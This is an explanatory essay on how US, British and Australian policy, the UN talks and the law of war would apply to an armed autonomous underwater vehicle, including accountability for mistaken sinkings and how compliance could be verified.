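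Gubrud (2015) had already objected that the original directive allowed immediate development of semi-autonomous weapons, including ones meant to kill people. The objection has grown stronger as recognition software has improved. An operator who approves a target every 15 seconds is still selecting targets, so the weapon stays semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered an update in June 2026, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, it might have to examine the software's target recommendations as closely as the weapon's launch.

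Defenders reply that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A gun shooting down incoming missiles may have seconds to respond, while a submarine tracking a ship may have hours, so a fixed rule would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. They also point to the review procedure. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added no major new limits, but that its flow chart and working group made the review practical for officials to carry out. Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the directive needed updating but not a broad rewrite.

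The word "appropriate" alone seems to rule out very little. Three officials who wanted a UUV to attack any frigate in a strait could decide that setting the area and the class of ship was appropriate. But they would have to sign that decision and support it with test results, which is a real obstacle for a weapon whose software often mistakes freighters for warships. The size of that obstacle depends on whether officials ever refuse, and the public has no record of refusals.

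As of July 2026, Tan had found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct denial. This might be because the review deters developers, because they are designing weapons to stay in the semi-autonomous category, or because the technology was not ready. If the directive counted mines, CAPTOR, which was in service for decades, would be an example of such a weapon.

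Another criticism is that the categories don't fit real weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many weapons fall under several definitions, depending on their operating mode. The 2023 text partly addresses this by requiring a review if any mode is autonomous and no exemption applies.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A classified annex to the memorandum was due by the same deadline, so some of the current policy may be secret.

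The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a UUV that is out of contact. If the Pentagon took this definition literally, it would have trouble approving autonomous release underwater. It could instead decide that limits set before departure provide enough control.

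A week later, Democratic senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite (Gallego, 2026). Besides accidents, Gallego raised the possibility that an enemy might trick an American weapon into attacking allied forces or civilians so that the host country would withdraw permission to use its bases. Gallego also asked whether allies were briefed when autonomous weapons were in or passing through their territory.

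Congress may put some of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it is also meant to make "appropriate" more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene, send their controllers enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets.

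These conditions are practical for a jet with a working link. A submerged UUV could keep the records, but it could not normally send monitoring data during an attack. The draft could restrict armed UUVs much more than the current directive does if Congress passed it and courts or officials read it strictly. A looser reading might accept data that the UUV sent when it next surfaced, after the attack.

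The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026 the GAO reported that AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. These compliance and staffing problems make the directive's broader promises less convincing, though they don't show that any weapon skipped a senior review. The Senate draft would give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

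### A supplier's terms as a limit

Companies that supply AI can set their own limits. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons, which the directive would allow after a review. Early in 2026, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards from its contract, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

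The June memorandum made such limits harder to keep. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people saw the rule on contracts as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

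A supplier's refusal can delay a weapon that depends on its product and draw public attention to a use the directive would allow. But it only weakly limits armed UUVs, because the software that recognises a ship's sound need not come from a company that makes general-purpose AI models. The Pentagon can also look for another supplier or write its own software.

### British and Australian policy, and a shared submarine

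British policy is less detailed about approvals. Lundgren and Wood quote 2022 doctrine that says Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft "and has no intention of developing them". That statement covers only aircraft, so it doesn't apply to Excalibur or its successors. A broader Ministry of Defence policy from the same year requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. A UUV with tight preset limits on area, target class and time might therefore satisfy British policy without a communications link.

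Australia described its approach in 2019 as a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from design and legal review to training and the orders for a particular operation. This also allows control through limits set before departure. Both countries have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has not joined, but the directive still requires legal reviews.

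All three countries could therefore approve a UUV that chose a frigate as its target within preset limits. They differ more in who must approve it and on what evidence. The United States has published a test for when a weapon needs a senior review, whereas the British term "context-appropriate" gives officials even less guidance than the American "appropriate".

If an Australian operator controlled a British UUV carrying an American torpedo, the directive would bind the US Defense Department but not the Royal Navy or the operator. It would apply to American work on the UUV's targeting software, and transfers of American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to other countries also require the department's approval. The United States could supply the torpedo on the condition that its allies observe US limits, but it would have to rely on them to do so once the UUV had left port.

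Britain would probably have to approve the UUV as a weapon before its navy used it. The Australian operator would remain subject to Australian law and orders. Australian doctrine from 2024, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines control as authority over part of the activities of other organisations, including ones "not normally under their command". An Australian could therefore control the UUV while a British officer kept command. If the UUV sank the wrong ship, each government could blame another's decision.

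The simplest solution is for the UUV to follow the strictest of the three countries' rules, much as countries in a coalition already refuse particular missions for their own forces. But if one country insisted on permission for every attack and the UUV was too deep to communicate, this could remove the military reason for sharing the vehicle. Alternatively, the governments could agree which country's rules apply on each patrol and forbid changes while the UUV is out of contact.

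A more ambitious idea is to store the rules in the vehicle's software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and having software check its actions against the law in force at that moment. The systems it discusses include autonomous weapons. In principle, such software could switch from British to Australian limits when the operator changed. But a submerged UUV would have only the rules it last received, and a programmer would first have to turn "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" into conditions a computer could test.

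## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

An Australian operator, a British uncrewed underwater vehicle and an American torpedo would come under three sets of national rules. A treaty could in principle put all three under the same rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including ones on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

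The members held three informal meetings before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and governments should check whether new weapons are lawful. The principles are not binding. They allow people to play their part at different stages of a weapon's life, so a navy could argue that a UUV complies if people set its limits before it left port.

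### The draft text

In 2023 the members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft rules without first deciding whether they would become a treaty or a voluntary code. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On a plain reading, this covers a UUV that attacks any frigate of a set class. It probably also covers a torpedo mine, whereas the US directive excludes mines. But a navy could argue that a simple mine falls outside the definition because it only detects a ship and does not identify it.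 Governments also have a precedent for excluding naval weapons, because the CCW's own protocol on mines does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the experts' long argument over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect the weapon afterwards. Drafts from 2025 also listed practical measures, such as limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A submerged UUV could stay within all of those limits without a communications link, but it would struggle to meet a requirement for control during the patrol.

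In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African countries joined the call. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

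Opinions of the text depend partly on which version people are judging. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft report and asked governments to strengthen it further, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called the version that the group adopted in September "heavily watered-down". Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

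### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he asked the delegates in a video message for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting the negotiations.

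Løvold describes how the proposal weakened over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets round the important words, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer a commitment to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

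The experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

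In 2021 the members asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The new mandate also uses the word "elaborate", but it replaces "possible measures" with "an instrument", and the experts now have an agreed text to start from. That is some progress for five years' work. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and nothing in the new mandate gives Russia or the United States a reason to change its position.

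A majority of CCW members can call a conference to consider a new protocol, although adopting one would again require consensus in practice. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Those governments concluded both treaties without the United States, Russia or China, but the treaties still changed what many armies buy. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way might bind Britain and Australia but not the United States, which would make a shared submarine harder to operate.

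### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by large majorities, but they don't bind governments. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views, and more than 73 contributed. The second passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The third passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

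The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution some weeks before the full Assembly does. It voted 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 countries supported the latest resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support has therefore been high and roughly steady.

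These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. A government can vote for more talks without accepting any particular rule. In November 2026, even the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States has also hardened its position. It voted for a related resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025, arguing that the resolution risked creating "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

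### What each side wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It would ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict, whether because of their design or how people use them. It would also ban weapons that target people, as Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed since 2021 that governments allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of use, and keep civilians out of the places where the weapons operate. It also wants a human to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

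Campaigners support much the same treaty but centre it on "meaningful human control", a term that a British campaign group popularised in 2013. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that the experts' text is ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Campaigners also warn that delay makes regulation harder. ICRC (2026), which sets out what the organisation wanted from governments that year, likewise warns that the risks will be harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely.

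Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles meant to spell out what the law of war already requires of autonomous weapons. The articles would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and call for measures such as limits on targets, time and area. All three AUKUS countries were therefore willing to put preset limits in writing, though they didn't regard them as new law.

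The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners usually admit. Its basic rules apply to every weapon, including ones that governments had not imagined when they wrote the rules. A detailed treaty might also forbid a weapon that would have made fewer mistakes than a tired crew, and a government that cheated would gain an advantage over those that complied. But the existing rules leave the hard questions to the government that wants the weapon. They do not specify how often software may mistake a freighter for a frigate, or how old an order may be when a weapon acts on it. A short treaty could settle some of these questions, which the countries that proposed the 2023 articles had evidently considered.

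### The moral case against autonomous release

Many opponents of autonomous release would object even if the software made no mistakes. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office told reporters in August 2026 that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being", above all the decision to take a life. According to the United Nations, Egypt argued during the debate on the first resolution that an algorithm should not be in full control of a decision to kill.

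The idea behind these statements is that killing somebody can be justified only if a person has weighed the reasons and is willing to answer for it. Software can't do either. An ICRC expert objected that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A person can also show mercy without being ordered to, as when a soldier doesn't shoot an enemy who is bathing or asleep.

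The usual reply is that war already kills people nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew firing at coordinates doesn't know who is there, and a submarine crew that sinks a ship rarely sees its victims. It is hard to explain why a sailor's death would be less dignified because software chose the frigate. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and that sparing a submarine crew's lives also matters morally.

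These replies are stronger when the target is a frigate than when it is a person. A weapon that hunts individuals has to use shape or movement to identify soldiers who may be attacked, and there is more opportunity for mercy in those attacks. For a ship, the moral argument depends mostly on whether a human weighed the attack at some point. A commander who ordered an attack on one class of warship in one strait weighed some of what was at stake, though not the refugees who boarded on the way. The dignity argument therefore supports narrow orders at sea more clearly than it supports a complete ban.

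### The legal tests for an attack

The law of war imposes three main requirements on any attack, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The best-known statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, but its rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For combat between ships, lawyers rely more on customary law and the San Remo Manual.

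The principle of distinction is hard to apply when a target's identity is in doubt. A commander who is unsure whether a ship is a troop carrier should treat it as civilian, but the law doesn't state how certain the commander must be before attacking, and software must be given a numerical threshold. A navy that let a UUV fire on alarms that were wrong two times in three, as in the earlier invented example, would surely violate the principle.

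Proportionality is harder to turn into a number. The military advantage of sinking an empty tanker depends on how the war is going, and the harm includes the oil that might reach a fishing coast. A commander can estimate both before the UUV leaves, but the estimates get less reliable every day.

The treaty places the duties to take precautions on people who "plan or decide upon an attack", so it matters when an attack begins. If the whole 12-hour patrol is one attack, the commander can fulfil these duties in port. If each launch is an attack, somebody has to decide on each one, which is impossible while the UUV is out of contact unless the earlier decision counts. Defenders of preset limits favour the first reading. It is reasonable for an order to sink two named frigates tonight, but much less so for a month-long patrol, because the commander would be "deciding" on attacks nobody yet knows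 anything about.

The word "feasible" raises a similar difficulty. A navy might claim that looking for a white flag was not feasible because its UUV had no camera, even though the navy chose to send that vehicle. A rule that judged feasibility only by the equipment on board would reward navies for buying vehicles that can't check.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to disclose the result. Some governments have no regular procedure for these reviews.

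An armed UUV might be lawful in an area of open ocean that only warships use and unlawful in a strait full of ferries, so a legal review that simply approved or rejected it would be nearly useless. The reviewers would need the error rates of the vehicle's recognition software in each kind of traffic, and the commander who wrote the mission orders would need to know the conditions attached to the approval.

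Software also changes more easily than a torpedo. A sonar program that adjusts itself at sea, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, may no longer be the version the lawyers approved. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might cover such a program, depending on how much it could change. A navy could avoid the problem by freezing the software before departure, but the UUV would then cope less well with unfamiliar waters.

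### Who answers for a neutral ship

Critics say that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap: unlawful deaths for which nobody can be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early version of this argument in 2007, and Human Rights Watch has developed it since.

Suppose a UUV leaves port with orders to attack one class of enemy frigate and loses contact on the second day. On the fifth day, its software mistakes the engines of a neutral grain ship for a frigate's. The UUV launches a torpedo, and 14 of the ship's crew die.

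The operator on duty is unlikely to be prosecuted, because they neither ordered the attack nor could have stopped it. The commander who signed the orders is a more likely defendant. To convict a commander of the war crime of attacking civilians, the International Criminal Court generally needs proof of intent and knowledge, which can include knowing that something will happen in the ordinary course of events. If the commander knew from test reports that two in three alarms would be false, a prosecutor could argue that the commander should have expected the UUV to sink a harmless ship. That argument would probably fail if the error rate in the reports was one in fifty. A military court might still punish negligence, such as sending the UUV into a shipping lane without checking the traffic.

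Senior officers can also be liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. This doctrine helps little here, because a UUV can't commit a crime, and the doctrine requires a human offender under the officer's command.

Responsibility could also lie with the people who built or approved the UUV. An engineer who hid bad test results, or an official who read bad results and approved the UUV anyway, may have done something seriously wrong. But dozens of people may have worked on the software, each making a defensible choice. The sailors' families could sue the manufacturer, but American courts often protect contractors that followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. Lawsuits against a foreign government usually fail in national courts because foreign governments have immunity.

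The country that sent the UUV is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the neutral country could demand compensation from it without identifying a guilty person. The sending country might reply that it made an honest and reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" to make countries pay for serious violations even when no individual has committed a crime.

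People who doubt the accountability gap can point to the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Humans made every decision, yet nobody went to prison. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The case suggests that keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that anyone will be punished.

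The Vincennes case answers the strongest version of the argument well, but investigators could question the cruiser's crew and find out how they had misread the aircraft. For the grain ship, they would have only a software log, and only if the UUV returned. The gap is mainly in criminal law, for deaths that nobody intended, and it predates autonomous weapons. Autonomy widens it by spreading the decision among more people, and governments could narrow it by requiring the commander to sign for a stated error rate. Devitt's advance control directive would do nearly this.

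### How the rules fit the sea

Diplomats in Geneva have mostly had land and air weapons in mind. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was unusual in devoting a paper to autonomous weapons at sea, *Testing the Waters*, in 2015. It examined why militaries might want to use such weapons there, including the difficulty of communicating underwater and the smaller number of civilians. Lawyers who specialise in naval warfare, such as Michael Schmitt and David Goddard in 2016, have mostly tried to apply existing rules to uncrewed vessels instead of proposing new ones.

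The ICRC's ban on targeting people would have little effect on an armed UUV, because its target is a vessel. The ban would apply if the UUV's software looked for swimmers or sailors, but not if it looked for a frigate with 200 sailors aboard. It may seem odd to protect a soldier on a beach but not the frigate's crew. The ban's defenders can answer that a warship is much easier to identify as military than a person is, and that everyone aboard normally belongs to the armed forces or works for them.

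Limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature would matter much more. A frigate meets that test, but a freighter becomes a military target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition, and sonar can't detect what is in the hold. Under this limit, a UUV could attack the frigate without further orders but would need a human decision to attack the freighter. This rule fits what the software can recognise better than any other proposed. It would also remove one of the main wartime uses of submarines, sinking supply ships, so navies would resist it.

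An autonomous UUV could hardly comply with the additional rules that protect neutral merchant ships. Under the San Remo Manual, an attacker who suspects such a ship of carrying contraband may sink it only after warning the crew, and only if they then clearly refuse to stop or accept a search. An uncrewed submerged vehicle can't conduct the search, and it would have to reveal itself to give the warning.

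The Second Geneva Convention requires each side to take all possible measures without delay after a battle at sea to search for the shipwrecked and wounded. A 12-metre UUV can't take survivors aboard, and crewed submarines have much the same problem. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 began rescuing survivors of the British liner Laconia, which it had just sunk, and towed their lifeboats until an American aircraft attacked it. The German navy then ordered its submarines to stop such rescues.

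A UUV could still help survivors by releasing a buoy that waited until the vehicle was a few kilometres away, then broadcast the position of the sinking on the international distress frequency. The broadcast would reveal little, since the target's own side would usually know by then that something had happened. But an hour's delay can kill people in cold water, and if the UUV had misidentified its target, the buoy might mislead rescuers about what had sunk. A treaty could require such a buoy without settling any of the larger disputes.

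Human supervision is the part of the ICRC's proposal that is hardest to apply at sea. The proposal requires that someone be able to intervene in time, which would rule out autonomous release by a UUV that is out of contact, even in an empty ocean. A government could comply by making the UUV hold fire whenever it lost its link, or it could ask for an exception for releases within narrow preset limits. The exception would be easiest to defend for attacks on warships far from civilian traffic, over a period of hours rather than weeks. Granting it would also give any army whose drones are jammed a reason to ask for a similar exception on land.

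### Checking that anyone obeys

Inspectors can count a UUV's torpedo tubes, but they can't tell from outside whether it needs human permission to fire. A navy could show them software that requires this permission and load a different version afterwards. No navy would let foreigners examine its target library, since that would show which ships the UUV can recognise.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to investigate alleged violations. Each weapon would keep a record of every use of force, including the human order behind it. The armed forces would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit only the hash with an international body. The full record would stay secret unless somebody alleged a violation. The government would then produce it, and inspectors would check it against the hash.

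The method would be fairly practical for an uncrewed jet, which could send its hash within seconds of firing. A UUV might be unable to transmit for a week, and its navy could falsify the record in that time. Sealed equipment on the vehicle could make forgery harder by calculating the hash at the moment of launch, but the record would still be lost if the UUV sank.

After the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, investigators recovered torpedo parts from the seabed and concluded that North Korea had fired the weapon, which North Korea denied. Such parts can indicate who made a torpedo, but they are the same whether it was launched on a human's order or by software.

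The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors or other means of verification, and no army has made such lasers a regular weapon of war. But doctors can recognise eyes burned by a laser, so a violator would expect to be caught. A government that broke a rule on autonomous release, however, could say that an operator had approved the attack, and without a trustworthy record nobody could disprove this.
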